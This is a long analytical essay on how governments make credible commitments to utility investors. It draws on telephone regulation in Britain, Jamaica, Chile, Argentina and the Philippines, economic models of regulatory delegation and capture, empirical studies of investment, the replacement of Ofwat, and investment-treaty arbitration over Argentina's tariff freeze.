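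Administrative skill is easier to acquire than legal authority. From 1997 Britain's development agency spent half a million pounds over two years on Jamaica's new utility regulator, and an economist from the British telephone regulator worked with the Jamaican staff for eighteen months. But until 2000 a flaw in the law meant the Jamaican regulator could only advise on telephone regulation, and Cable & Wireless refused to pay the levy meant to fund it. An official from the development agency thought the training would have achieved more if Jamaica had passed the necessary legislation first.

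## Five telephone systems compared

Levy and Spiller drew their conclusions from the telephone systems of Britain, Jamaica, Chile, Argentina and the Philippines. In all five, more people wanted telephones than the network could serve, and adding lines required investment. Galal and Nauriyal (1995), in *Regulation of Telecom in Developing Countries*, put the wait for a telephone at 5.7 years in Chile, 9 in Jamaica and 14.7 in the Philippines.

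### Britain: a price limit inside a licence

Investors had reason to be wary of British governments, which usually controlled Parliament and had little to fear from judicial review. According to *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994), ministers held telephone charges down under public ownership during the inflation of the early 1970s, and by 1975 the service was losing money. Charges rose by an average of 66 percent in 1976, but the value of the network's equipment still shrank by about 5 percent a year until 1980.

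British courts, however, had a strong tradition of enforcing contracts, so when the government sold just over half of British Telecom (BT) in 1984, it put the price limit into the company's 25-year licence. For five years, BT could raise the average price of a group of services, which made up about half its sales, by no more than inflation minus 3 percent.

The regulator, the Director General of Telecommunications, could propose an amendment to BT's licence at any time. If BT agreed, the minister could either sign the amendment or, within 14 days, send it to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, a separate body with a tradition of independence. If the commission found the amendment against the public interest, the licence stayed as it was.

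If BT refused a licence amendment, the regulator had to persuade the commission that the existing terms were harming the public interest and that the amendment would remedy the harm. The inquiry took about six months. The commission could reject the regulator's amendment but could not impose one of its own. The minister could stop the inquiry only on grounds of national security, and could not amend the licence without the regulator's recommendation.

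The commission was willing to refuse the regulator. In 1989 it agreed that premium-rate chat lines were harming telephone customers, but it did not support the remedy the regulator wanted. The regulator's lawyers advised against changing the licence without the commission's support, because BT could easily have challenged the change in court.

Spiller and Vogelsang analyse the procedure as a game between these four parties. Suppose BT's price is 110, the regulator wants 90 and the commission wants 85. The regulator can get 90 because the commission prefers it to 110, and BT knows this and gives in. A new government then takes office and wants 70. It cannot propose an amendment itself, so the price stays at 90 until the government can appoint a new regulator and new commissioners, who serve terms of several years.

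The procedure gives BT less help when its price is too low. Suppose the price has slipped to 87 and the regulator agrees to restore it to 90. The hostile minister can send the agreement to the commission, which prefers 87 and will block it. BT's remaining protection was the price limit's expiry date. If nobody had agreed on a new limit by then, BT could charge whatever it liked.

The government also tried to give voters a stake in the company. More than two million people bought shares, and over a million of them bought fewer than 400 each. The shares were sold at 130 pence and closed the first day at about 175. Many buyers sold at a profit, and the proportion of shares held by individuals fell from 39 to 29 percent within about six months. The government also licensed a competitor, Mercury, which had its own reasons to object if the regulator pushed BT's prices too low.

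The regulator tightened BT's price limit three times, raising the required yearly cut in real prices from 3 percent to 4.5 percent in 1989, 6.25 percent in 1991 and 7.5 percent in 1993. Over four years, a 3 percent yearly cut lowers real prices by 11 percent, and a 7.5 percent cut lowers them by 27 percent. Spiller and Vogelsang see the tightening mostly as a response to falling costs and growing competition. BT's profits stayed high, and it cut about 68,000 jobs between 1990 and 1993.

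BT agreed to every change, though not always freely. In June 1992 the regulator told its managers about the 7.5 percent figure only the night before announcing it to the press. If they refused, he would ask the commission for an inquiry broad enough to consider breaking up the company. The managers took longer than the two weeks he had offered, then accepted.

Investment in British telecommunications grew strongly in the 1980s, but BT's fixed assets had started to grow three years before the sale, in 1981, when the government let it raise prices to pay for new equipment. The same party also stayed in power from 1979 to 1997, so, as Spiller and Vogelsang acknowledge, the licence had not faced a hostile government when they judged it a success.

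After Labour won the 1997 election, it left BT in private hands but imposed a one-off tax on the privatised utilities, of which BT paid about £500 million. BT's licence had protected it from sudden changes to its price limit but could not stop Parliament from taxing it. In 2003 Parliament replaced individual telecommunications licences with general rules. BT had many competitors by then, so the change mattered much less than it would have in 1984.

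### Jamaica: a promise too good to last

Jamaica inherited Britain's system of government, including courts that enforce contracts, with a final appeal to judges in London. A colonial licence of 1945 gave the telephone company a right to a minimum return, which it could enforce in court, and service grew modestly. The licence of 1966 set a maximum return but no minimum, and left prices to the new public utility commission. An American company, Continental Telephone, bought the business in 1967 and promised to expand the network at existing prices. The company's real return on its shareholders' money had fallen to 1 percent by 1974 and was zero in 1975, the year Continental sold the business to the government.

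Over the next twelve years, the number of lines grew by about 4 percent a year. The telephone business became profitable in the 1980s, largely because of international calls, but demand grew faster than the network. The government could not easily borrow to expand it because a World Bank loan agreed in 1983 restricted public borrowing and capital spending (Lodge and Stirton, *Globalisation and Regulatory Autonomy in Small Developing States*, 2002). Between 1987 and 1990 the government sold control to the British company Cable & Wireless.

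According to Spiller, the licences issued in 1988 gave the company a 25-year monopoly, renewable for another 25 years, and required prices to yield an after-tax profit of 17.5 to 20 percent of shareholders' equity. The company revalued its assets every year so that inflation would not erode the guarantee. If the minister rejected a price increase, an arbitrator would set prices that kept profits within the range. The company could invest without permission. If the government cancelled the licences and the company found no other buyer, the state might have to buy the assets at market value.

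These terms removed nearly all the discretion that had ruined Continental. Spiller and Tommasi accept that an exclusive licence and an assured return may be the only way to attract investors where governments are strongly tempted to take advantage of a company.

The network then grew by about 9 percent a year, from 81,710 lines in 1988 to 106,181 in 1991, and the real value of fixed assets rose by 75 percent. It isn't certain how much of this was due to the licences. The telephone companies had already been earning 15 to 18 percent under state control in the mid-1980s, and a minister announced a five-year, $600 million expansion in April 1988, before the public share sale. Spiller concedes that some of the expansion might have happened anyway, but points out that earlier plans had failed for lack of money.

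Spiller also used the share price to test whether investors believed the guarantee. If they discounted future profits at a real rate of 19 percent, which he considered reasonable for Jamaica, the promised profits were worth about 21 US cents a share. The shares were trading at around 20 cents, so investors seemed to expect the government to keep its word. But at a discount rate of 15 percent, the profits would have been worth 37 cents a share, and a price of 20 cents would have implied that investors seriously doubted the guarantee. The result depends too heavily on the discount rate to establish whether they believed it.

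The guarantee was also unlikely to survive for 25 years. Spiller assumes the company paid out 4 percent of its equity each year in dividends. If it earned 17.5 percent and reinvested the rest, its equity would grow by 13.5 percent a year after inflation. After 25 years, both the equity and the profit that prices had to cover would be nearly 24 times as large. Galal and Nauriyal, by contrast, put Jamaica's economic growth at 1.9 percent a year. The company could have slowed the increase by paying larger dividends, but a fast-growing company that reinvests its profits at a fixed rate of return will eventually need more than its customers can pay.

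For a while, foreigners paid much of the company's guaranteed profit. The real price of domestic calls in 1991 was less than a third of its 1980 level, and the company made up the difference on international calls, especially from the fees foreign telephone companies paid to have their calls connected. Jamaican voters therefore had little reason to object to the guarantee. In 1997 the American regulator ordered American companies to cut what they paid per minute from 57.5 cents to 19 cents by 2001. As those fees fell, the guaranteed profit would have to come increasingly from Jamaicans.

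Few Jamaicans would have lost money if the government had reduced the telephone company's profits. In 1988 the government had told share buyers that it intended to keep 40 percent of the company, but by November 1990 it had sold almost all of its shares and Cable & Wireless owned 79 percent.

Stirton and Lodge describe how the government began to undermine the monopoly. In 1990 Prime Minister Manley had promised in a letter to strengthen it in law to get a good price for the state's remaining shares. A bill to do so met wide opposition in 1993, and the government shelved it. After the 1997 election a new minister licensed five satellite operators, some of which let callers bypass Cable & Wireless's international service. When the company went to court, the Attorney General argued that the government had acted unconstitutionally when it granted the 1988 licences.

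Cable & Wireless agreed in 1999 to give up its monopoly in stages. It had other reasons to settle, since its head office in London was turning from ordinary telephone calls to business and data services. Still, the licences had lasted eleven years, and Cable & Wireless fared far better under them than Continental had under its own.

Jamaica's promise to investors might have lasted longer if it had been less generous. Spiller thought the government could have opened telephone equipment, mobile services and data services to competition with little political difficulty, and he called the failure to do so a political mistake. The company would have kept its monopoly on international calls and most of the money that paid for cheap domestic service. A return linked to interest rates would also have been easier to defend than a fixed 17.5 percent. However, every adjustable term gives officials something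 to manipulate, and Jamaica had adopted rigid terms because investors had lost money under flexible ones.

### Chile: prices for an imaginary company

Chile committed itself by statute. The military government passed a telecommunications law in 1982 and added detailed pricing rules in 1987, shortly before it sold control of the main telephone company. Every five years, officials work out what an efficient company would have to charge to cover its costs and earn a fair return. If the company disputes the figures, three experts examine them, one chosen by each side and one by agreement.

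Suppose an efficient company would need 18 per unit of service, so the price is set at 18. A real company that spends 20, including its cost of capital, loses 2 per unit, and one that spends 16 gains 2 until the next review. The company cannot raise its price by wasting money, and officials cannot lower it just because profits look high. But Galal and Nauriyal point out that the two sides can disagree about what an efficient company would look like. An official who wants a lower price can assume cheaper equipment or fewer staff.

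Galal and Nauriyal consider Chile the most successful of the seven countries they studied. They credit competition, this method of setting prices, and the difficulty of changing the law in a country where several parties share the legislature and the executive cannot act alone. After the sale, the telephone company doubled its capacity in four years.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Chile had no elected legislature until 1990, so the military government could easily have rewritten the law during the first two or three years after the sale. Investors may have expected a divided Congress to protect the law later. They may also have trusted the military government because it was committed to private ownership and had little need to win votes by keeping call prices low.

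The law stayed in force after Chile returned to democracy. In 1994 the country opened long-distance service to competition, and prices fell sharply. The calculation of local prices remained contentious, and in 2002 the company sued the state for damages, claiming that mistakes in the 1999 review had held its prices below the level the law required.

### Argentina: a sale before there was a regulator

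When Carlos Menem became president of Argentina in 1989, prices were rising by thousands of percent a year and the state could not pay its debts. Customers of the state telephone company, ENTEL, waited about two years for a line, and fewer than half of local calls went through. Menem wanted to sell the company quickly and reduce the foreign debt, so buyers paid mostly in Argentine government bonds, which were trading at about a fifth of their face value.

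The government settled the terms by decree and kept changing them. In September 1989 it planned to create three regional monopolies, but by January 1990 it planned only two. In April it offered a 16 percent return on assets for two years, followed by price increases capped at inflation minus 2 percent for five years and inflation minus 4 percent for another three. It was unclear whether the 16 percent was a minimum or a maximum, though the official running ENTEL called it a maximum. The regulator could disallow spending and impose fines, and companies could appeal only to the executive.

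The government created this regulator by decree on 22 June 1990, four days before choosing the buyers, and placed it inside a minor ministry. Seven groups had qualified to bid, but only three did. One of them, led by the American company Bell Atlantic, could not raise the money. The government sold one region to each of the other two groups, one led by Telefónica of Spain and the other by the Italian and French state telephone companies.

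Politicians then complained that the buyers would earn too much, and the government withdrew the 16 percent return before the handover. It offered monthly price increases tied to inflation and the exchange rate instead. It also raised the opening price by 42 percent and abolished a 31.5 percent tax on calls without reducing what customers paid. The companies took over on 8 November 1990. On 1 April 1991 a law to stop inflation banned these automatic increases. The government also demanded a 10.3 percent price cut, and the companies agreed to 5 percent. In November 1991 the two sides agreed to set prices in dollars and raise them with American inflation, an arrangement that lasted until the crisis of 2002.

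The companies earned enough to be patient. In roughly their first year, they made about $700 million together after tax, before interest and depreciation. The buyers owned 60 percent, so their share was about $420 million, a third of the $1.25 billion Spiller estimates they paid.

Spiller called the sale a missed opportunity because Menem's party had more control over Congress than most Argentine governments could expect, and could have passed a detailed telephone law first. Menem's government did pass a law similar to Chile's before selling most of the electricity industry.

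### The Philippines: friends in office

The Philippine Long Distance Telephone Company had been private since 1928, so there was no privatization in which the government could design new safeguards. The company relied instead on its ties to those in power. In 1967, when Ferdinand Marcos was president, its American owner sold control to a group of Filipino businessmen led by Ramon Cojuangco. Marcos later ruled as a dictator, and in 2006 the country's Supreme Court found that a large block of shares in the group's holding company had really belonged to him.

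A president who secretly owns part of a company has a reason not to cut its prices, but the arrangement protects investors only while that president stays in power. If the president has a 10 percent chance of losing office each year, the company faces a revision hazard of 0.10, which in the earlier example raised the price it needed from 18 to 28. When Marcos fell in 1986, the company was fortunate that his successor, Corazon Aquino, was born a Cojuangco. Ramon Cojuangco's son ran the company during her presidency.

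From 1973, customers had to buy shares in the company before they could get a telephone. Spiller and Tommasi note that a company can put less of its own money at risk by making customers finance the equipment. The share requirement also excludes anyone who cannot afford the shares.

In 1981, the Philippines had 0.9 telephone lines per 100 people, compared with 2.6 in Jamaica and 3.4 in Chile. Income per person was only about half of Jamaica's, which accounts for some of the difference. But the wait for a telephone was nearly fifteen years, so many people who wanted one could not get one. Galal and Nauriyal blame the shortage on weak commitment and on the government's failure to learn the company's true costs or give it reasons to be efficient, so the shortage cannot be attributed to political ties alone.

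The company's privileged position ended in the 1990s. In 1993 President Fidel Ramos ordered it to connect its network to its competitors' networks, and the government required new mobile and international companies to install hundreds of thousands of landlines. The number of landlines grew quickly, but many of the new ones had no customers.

### Promises kept and lines built

The lifespan of each promise broadly fits Levy and Spiller's theory. Argentina's president could issue a new decree at will, and his promise of monthly price increases lasted less than five months. Jamaica's government needed the company's consent to change the licence and took eleven years to get it. Britain's first price limit ran for its full five-year term. In Chile, the pricing method survived a change from dictatorship to democracy.

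Investment fits the theory less well. Argentina went from about 10 lines per 100 people in 1990 to roughly 21 in 2000, under rules that Spiller had judged too weak to encourage long-term investment. Chile grew faster, reaching about the same level from a lower starting point.

High prices probably explain much of this, since they let the Argentine companies recover their money very quickly. In 1992 a daytime call from Buenos Aires to a city 50 kilometres away cost 23 US cents a minute. The licences also set targets for new lines, and companies that missed them risked fines and the loss of their monopoly. Weak commitment may therefore have hurt Argentina more through high telephone bills than through lines that were never built, and counting lines would not reveal that harm.

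The comparison is harder because digital equipment was making networks cheaper during these years and governments almost everywhere were opening telephone markets to competition. Some of the growth in all five countries would have happened under any regulatory rules.

Britain and Jamaica differed most clearly in how they treated a company's falling costs and growing profits. BT's price limit became stricter at each review, so the company shared its savings with customers. Jamaica's licences let the company's profit grow with its equity and gave customers no comparable share. By the late 1990s, Jamaica's government could gain more from ending the arrangement than from keeping it. The British regulator could get lower prices through the procedure in the licence, so it had much less reason to challenge the licence.

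## Independent regulators and what the investment data show

BT's licence protected the company by putting its price limit in writing. A government can also protect investors by letting a regulator who thinks utilities should earn a decent return set the price. It gives the regulator a term that runs past the next election and promises not to overrule the result. The economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed the same remedy for inflation in 1985. A government that might let prices rise to create a short boom can hand monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than ministers do.

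As Blackman and Zeckhauser found, the regulator should lean somewhat towards the company. Evans, Levine and Trillas (2006) work out how far it should lean in *Lobbies, Delegation and the Under-investment Problem in Regulation*.

### How far to favour the company

Suppose customers spend 1,000 a year on a service whatever its price, so they buy 50 units at 20 or 100 units at 10. Each unit costs 10 to supply, and keeping up the network costs another 500 a year. The company breaks even at 20. By spending 100 this year on better equipment, it could cut next year's network costs from 500 to 350. (The example looks only one year ahead and ignores interest.)

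A government that cares only about customers will let the company spend the 100 and then set the price at about 15.4, which covers the running costs and the remaining 350 but none of the 100. The company expects this and doesn't invest, so customers keep paying 20. They would have been better off paying 18.2, the price at which the company also gets its 100 back.

Now let the government hand the decision to a regulator who counts each dollar of profit as worth α (alpha) dollars of benefit to customers. Unless the company would close at that price, the regulator chooses

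cαη / (α(η − 1) + 1),

where c is the cost of supplying a unit and η (eta) is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1 percent. In the example c is 10 and η is 1, so the price is simply 10α. A regulator with an α of 1.7 would set 17 after the investment, which is too low to repay the 100, so the company doesn't invest and the price has to stay at 20. With an α of 1.9 the price is 19, the company invests, and customers pay less than before. With an α of 2.2 the company also invests, but customers pay 22 and would have preferred the old equipment. Only values between about 1.82 and 2 help them.

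That range is narrow, though it widens when the investment saves more. Governments have to use candidates' records to find someone who falls within it. When Britain appointed a new rail regulator in 1999, a newspaper called him a "hawkish" lawyer who would make life harder for the train companies. Spain's first electricity regulator had run the competition authority, and the second had sat on the board of the state-owned electricity company.

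### Buying the same price with campaign money

A company can sometimes get this protection directly from politicians. In Evans and colleagues' other model, the government sets the price itself and two parties compete for votes. Some voters know what price each party would set, while the rest respond to campaign quality, which depends on money. Before the election, the company offers a party a donation in return for promising a higher price, and the party accepts if the donation wins at least as many votes as the higher price loses.

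If most voters are well informed, a donation large enough to tempt a party costs the company more than it would gain from the higher price, so it neither donates nor invests. With fewer informed voters, it donates to the party with the advantage and invests, but less than the efficient amount, because the other party's policy may still be adopted. When voters know very little, it donates to both parties and invests the efficient amount.

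Voters' ignorance therefore has the same effect as a regulator's sympathy for the company. If the parties are evenly matched, they promise the price that a regulator would choose with

α = δνb(1 − θ) / (dθ).

Here θ (theta) is the share of voters who understand the policy, d is how strongly those voters react to the price, and b is how strongly the other voters react to campaign spending. The company gives next year's profit a weight of δ (delta), and ν (nu) is the chance that a party's policy becomes law, which is one half for evenly matched parties. If θ falls from 50 to 40 percent, α rises by half.

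The donations can make this a bad deal for customers. Under these formulas, with the numbers from the earlier example, the price must exceed 30 before the company can recover both the 100 it invests and its donations to the two parties. Customers would rather pay 20 and do without the investment. Evans and colleagues think that finding the right regulator is probably easier than finding the right level of public ignorance, and it avoids the cost of lobbying.

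Their real example of partial capture is Spain, where governments and electricity companies had long settled matters in private. Investment was fairly high and the country had avoided system-wide blackouts, but critics found the industry inefficient and its prices misleading. The blackout-free record ended in April 2025, when nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power.

Both models assume that politicians keep a promise. In one, parties carry out their platforms because abandoning one would lose them voters' trust on every other issue. In the other, the government leaves its regulator alone. That promise is probably easier to keep than a promise to hold a price, because a minister who interferes has to dismiss someone or change the law, which people notice, whereas a price can fall below cost for years without any announcement.

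### Capture and abolition

A regulator chosen for sympathy with the company may end up serving it, which economists call capture. Nobody can observe α. Anyone who doesn't know the company's costs will find it hard to judge whether the price should be 19 or 22, and the regulator learns those costs mostly from the company.

Some American data suggest mild regulatory capture. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2026), in *Rate of return regulation revisited*, compared the returns that commissions allow shareholders with several measures of the cost of capital. They found a premium, and excess costs to consumers averaging $7 billion a year. Part of the premium could be fair compensation for the risk of a later price cut. But that risk doesn't explain why utilities' returns rise faster when the cost of capital goes up than they fall when it goes down, which happens because utilities choose when to ask for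 a new rate case.

A government that fears capture can write a fixed rule instead of delegating to a regulator. Montagnes and Wolton, in *Rule versus Discretion*, find that a rule's certainty can be worth more than a regulator's flexibility, even when the regulator is unbiased.

An agency also lasts only as long as the law that created it, and a British government with a majority in Parliament can repeal that law fairly easily. Evans and colleagues treat independent regulators and laws that resist change as imperfect substitutes. Chile relied on such a law and still attracted investors, even though cabinet ministers acted as the regulators. Britain was their example of independence. They noted in 2006 that Labour had made only minor changes to the system it inherited, but another Labour government is now replacing the water regulator.

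### Replacing Ofwat

Ofwat has controlled water companies' prices in England and Wales since privatisation in 1989. In July 2025 a commission led by Jon Cunliffe recommended a single regulator for England that would combine Ofwat's role with environmental and drinking-water regulation. The government announced the same day that it would abolish Ofwat, and published a white paper in January 2026.

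The Liberal Democrats, an opposition party, say in *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill* that ministers repeatedly promised a bill during 2026 but had published none by 2 December. A week earlier, the Cabinet Office's *Government unveils shift towards public control of vital utilities* (2026) gave 2027 as the year for the bill. Ofwat continues to regulate in the meantime. It has yet to decide on the rescue of Thames Water, according to Wraight's *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat* (2026), and it has provisionally approved up to £3.4 billion of extra investment by 13 companies.

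Replacing a regulator does not in itself cut prices, and investors may even gain in this case. Cunliffe's commission wanted the new body to supervise companies by working much more closely with them, which worries MPs. *Reforming the water sector* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (EFRA) Committee, tentatively supports the merger but raises concerns about capture and a lack of checks on the new regulator's powers.

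Investors should probably worry more about ministers' plans around the new regulator. The environment department has suggested that it will need the power to amend the main water legislation itself to get results quickly. The committee is right to want narrow limits on any such power, because it could let a minister rewrite the regulator's duties without a new Act, which would remove any need to abolish the regulator.

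The government also intends to move powers from independent public bodies into ministers' departments. The Water Bill would remove limits that keep the state's shareholding in each major water company below 3 percent, although ministers say the industry will still depend on private capital (Business Quarter, *Water Bill widens state ownership options*, 2026). The minister for water has also told Parliament of eight new councils of local leaders, businesses and others to influence planning in the industry (Hardy, *Regional water councils*, 2026).

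Water bills are due to rise by 36 percent between 2025 and 2030. Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, has warned of further steep increases at the next price review unless the government intervenes. The committee wants the new framework by 2030, about when that review takes effect, so anyone lending for a reservoir today can't tell who will set water prices in 2031 or under what law. But abolishing a regulator takes time, even for a united government. More than sixteen months after the decision to abolish this one, Parliament has yet to see a bill, and the companies keep their present price limits in the meantime.

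### American commissions under different governors

If a regulator's sympathies matter as much as the theory implies, investment should change when new regulators take over. This can be tested in the United States because many utility commissions change members often. In Michigan, the Republican share of the commission fell steeply after a Democrat won the governorship in 2002 and began to rise again under the next Republican governor. *Dynamic Natural Monopoly Regulation* (Lim and Yurukoglu, 2018) uses changes like this to study electricity distribution.

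Commissions with more Republicans allowed higher returns. Utilities that expected higher returns invested more, and their customers had fewer power cuts. But utilities also lost more electricity on the way to customers when Republicans held more seats, which Lim and Yurukoglu attribute to laxer monitoring.

Lim and Yurukoglu estimated the value of full commitment using a model in which utilities plan ahead for profit and regulators want low prices but cannot make binding promises. Conservative regulators care less about low prices than liberal ones do. Lim and Yurukoglu used past data to estimate how much investment it takes to reduce outages, and surveys of businesses' losses to value the reduction.

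In the simulation, full commitment gave utilities 60 percent more capital and cut outages by 18 percent, which would save the average American customer about 26 of the 145 minutes without power each year. Appointing the most conservative regulators, without any binding promise, achieved roughly half as much, according to Microeconomic Insights. In the model, choosing these more sympathetic regulators also brings laxer monitoring.

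Lim and Yurukoglu's 60 percent increase is a large result to rest on a simulation. In Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's data, a return on equity one percentage point higher goes with only 2 to 4 percent more capital. At that rate, a 60 percent increase would require a return well over ten points higher, which no commission would grant. The comparison is rough, since a utility may build little in response to a generous return that it expects the next commission to take back. Still, the gap is wide enough to suspect that investment responds too readily in Lim and Yurukoglu's model. The two studies are compatible on whether customers get a good deal, since Americans could be paying too much for their utilities' capital while too little of it goes into preventing outages.

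In 2011 Illinois tried something closer to a binding promise, a law that bypassed the usual rate case and authorised Commonwealth Edison, Chicago's electricity distributor, to invest $2.6 billion. The goals included cutting outages by 20 percent. Lim and Yurukoglu found that investment by Illinois utilities then rose relative to investment by neighbouring utilities. The law both approved a particular spending programme and made returns more predictable, so the increase doesn't show the effect of predictability alone.

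The episode also resembles the lobbying model. In 2020 Commonwealth Edison admitted that from about 2011 it had tried to influence legislation by arranging jobs and contracts for associates of the speaker of the Illinois House, and it agreed to pay a $200 million fine.

Evans and colleagues report that Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found lower electricity prices in states where voters elect commissioners and higher investment in states where politicians appoint them. This fits the theory, because voters choosing a regulator directly will tend to pick one who favours customers. But states seldom change how they choose commissioners, so the result may reflect other long-standing differences between them.

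### Counting power stations and telephone lines

American commissions are fairly similar by world standards, so most research on commitment compares countries. Much of it uses an index by the management scholar Witold Henisz that measures how hard it is for a government to change policy. When two people must agree to any change, a policy between their preferred positions is safe, because moving it either way would make one of them worse off. If their positions fall at random along a line, the stretch between them covers a third of the line on average, and with three people the stretch between the outermost two covers half. Henisz adjusts the score for party control, since a parliament led by the president's own party is less of an obstacle.

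Bergara, Henisz and Spiller, in *Political Institutions and Electric Utility Investment*, found more generating capacity in countries whose political institutions made the government's commitments more credible. In 2001 Henisz and Bennet Zelner reported a similar positive effect on the growth of telephone networks. Henisz (1999), in *The Institutional Environment for Infrastructure Investment*, extended the analysis from the usual three decades to about two centuries and found the same general result. These findings concern whole political systems. As Henisz and Zelner acknowledged, the index of political institutions isn't specific to utilities, so a government can't use it to estimate how many telephone lines it would gain by creating an independent regulator.

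More capacity isn't always a good sign. *Interest Groups, Veto Points, and Electricity Infrastructure Deployment* covers state-owned electric utilities in 78 countries from 1970 to 1994. Politicians who control such a utility may build power stations that nobody needs, and large industrial customers have a reason to object because they would have to help pay for them. Where those customers are influential, slower building may mean less waste.

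Studies of regulators themselves have given mixed results. According to Evans and colleagues, Scott Wallsten found in 1999 that telephone networks grew faster where privatisation was combined with a separate regulator. He counted every separate regulator, including those that took orders from a minister. Jordi Gual and Francesc Trillas built a more detailed index of independence, for a single year, and found no robust effect.

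John Cubbin and Jon Stern used a better design in a 2006 study of electricity in 28 developing countries from 1980 to 2001. They gave each country up to four points: one for a regulatory law, one for a regulator separate from the ministry, one for funding from licence fees instead of the government budget, and one for freedom from civil service pay scales. They compared each country with itself in other years, which removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as geography or a long tradition of honest courts. They also controlled for privatisation and competition.

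A country with all four points could expect roughly 15 to 25 percent more generating capacity per person in the long run than it would have had with none. The effect grew for at least three years and probably for more than ten, which is what we would expect if a regulator has to earn investors' trust. But governments seldom pass a regulatory law on its own. It often comes with a development loan, a price increase and a reforming finance minister, so comparing a country with its own past can't fully separate the law's effect from the effects of these other changes.

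### Contracts reopened in Latin America

Investment is only an indirect measure of whether promises were kept. In a 2004 book for the World Bank, J. Luis Guasch examined the promises directly by collecting more than 1,000 infrastructure concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean granted between the mid-1980s and 2000. A concession is a contract that lets a private company run a public service for a set period.

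The parties renegotiated 30 percent of these contracts, after an average of only 2.2 years. They reopened about 74 percent of the water contracts and 55 percent of the transport contracts, but about 10 percent of the electricity contracts. Companies requested 61 percent of the renegotiations, governments requested 26 percent, and the two sides jointly requested the rest. Most renegotiations gave the company more time to make its promised investments, and most raised charges.

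So both governments and companies engaged in hold-up, and companies seem to have done more of it. A bidder could win a contract by offering an unrealistically low price, then ask for better terms once the city depended on the company. Some requests were surely reasonable responses to recessions and devaluations, but the counts don't separate these from opportunistic ones.

Guasch also found that the parties renegotiated 17 percent of contracts where a regulator already existed and 61 percent where none did. This difference may have arisen because regulators were more common in industries with fewer disputes. In a hypothetical sample where regulators have no effect, electricity contracts might have a 10 percent chance of renegotiation and water contracts a 74 percent chance. If electricity made up 90 percent of the contracts with a regulator and 20 percent of those without, and water made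 up the rest, the renegotiation rates would be 16 percent with a regulator and 61 percent without.

Guasch, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Stéphane Straub later dealt with part of this problem by studying 307 water and transport contracts in five countries and allowing for differences in contract terms and economic conditions. Having a regulator in place still made it less likely that a company would get its contract reopened. It remains unclear whether governments that set up a regulator first also wrote better contracts.

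### Which comparisons deserve more trust

The same doubt applies to studies of whole countries. Countries with strong courts and independent regulators also tend to be richer, have more trained engineers and be better at collecting bills, so they would have more power stations in any case. Researchers can control for income and other measurable differences, but nobody has a good measure of government competence. Bergara and colleagues' comparison is therefore weaker evidence than Cubbin and Stern's, which at least removes the effect of permanent differences between countries.

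Comparisons within the United States are better still, because a governor's election can change a commission while leaving the Constitution, the currency and most of the state's laws as they were. The election may also change taxes or environmental policy, but far fewer things differ than between Chile and the Philippines. Lyon and Mayo's study, which found little sign of hold-up, has a similar advantage because it compares utilities under the same commission. Lim and Yurukoglu's estimates of the effects of more Republican commissioners are more reliable than their 60 percent figure, which depends on a kind of regulator that nobody has observed.

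All the American evidence, however, comes from commissions whose decisions are subject to courts that protect a utility's overall return, so it measures what a sympathetic regulator adds to that protection. Where judges defer to ministers, a new agency might add less, because ministers can ignore it, or more, because investors have little else to rely on. Cubbin and Stern's estimate is an average over 28 countries, some with much stronger courts than others, so a government in a country with weak courts could reasonably expect either.

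## Treaties and foreign tribunals as a guarantee

A government whose courts defer to ministers can still make its promises enforceable by letting outsiders decide whether it has kept them. It can do this by signing an investment treaty, in which states promise to treat each other's investors fairly and agree in advance that those investors may take them to arbitration. A French water company can then bring a claim against Argentina without Argentina's further consent or a contract that mentions arbitration.

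Each side usually picks one arbitrator, and a third presides. Many cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank. Under its 1965 convention, every member state must enforce an award of money as it would a final judgment of its own courts. The loser cannot appeal, but it can ask a second panel to annul the award on a few narrow grounds, such as arbitrators clearly exceeding their powers or failing to give reasons.

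### What the state owes

Investors most often rely on the promise of "fair and equitable treatment", which treaties seldom define. Arbitrators have taken it to forbid arbitrary decisions and unfair procedures, and to protect expectations that the state created to attract the investment. A tariff formula in a licence creates such an expectation much more clearly than a minister's speech. Most tribunals accept that a state may change its laws, but they disagree about how drastically it may do so when it has not specifically promised to keep them unchanged.

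Indirect expropriation is harder to prove, because a company generally has to show that it lost control of its investment or nearly all of the investment's value. A government can take much of what a utility has sunk in its network without meeting that standard. In the Argentine utility cases, tribunals generally rejected the expropriation claims but found that Argentina had treated the investors unfairly.

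Damages are usually the difference between what the investment would have been worth if the state had kept its promise and what it is worth now. The earlier unit of equipment is worth $100 when its output sells for $18 a year and it costs $5 a year to run. If the government fixes the price at 18 pesos and the peso falls to a third of a dollar, the price is worth $6. If running costs drop to $3 because wages are in pesos, the margin is $3, the unit is worth $23 and the damages are $77. But if the arbitrators expect the old price to return after five years, the damages are about $37.

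### Argentina's dollar tariffs

Argentina had promised the private owners of its gas networks that it would calculate tariffs in dollars and raise them in line with American producer prices. In January 2002, shortly after defaulting on its debt, it converted the tariffs to pesos at one peso to the dollar, froze them and let the peso fall. By the middle of the year, a dollar cost more than three pesos.

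CMS, an American company that owned about 29 percent of a gas pipeline business, had filed a claim in 2001 over suspended tariff increases and later added the freeze to it. In 2005 the tribunal awarded it $133.2 million. It also gave Argentina a year to buy CMS's shares for a further $2.148 million, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. The low price suggests the arbitrators thought the shares had little value left.

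The dispute between the province of Buenos Aires and Azurix, a water company controlled by the American energy company Enron, began before the crisis. Azurix paid almost $440 million for a concession in the province in 1999. By the company's account, which Spiller and Tommasi summarise, the province then refused to index tariffs, failed to build works it had promised and imposed a subsidy without paying for it. Azurix gave up the concession after about two years. In 2006 a tribunal ordered Argentina, which answers for its provinces, to pay $165 million. The arbitrators thought a well-informed buyer would have paid no more than $60 million for the concession, so they did not compensate Azurix for having overpaid, but they added about $105 million that it had invested later.

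### The defence of necessity

Argentina argued that the crisis had left it no choice. Its treaty with the United States allows either state to take measures necessary for public order or its essential security interests. General international law also has a defence of necessity, with stricter conditions. The measure must be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and the state must not have contributed to the danger.

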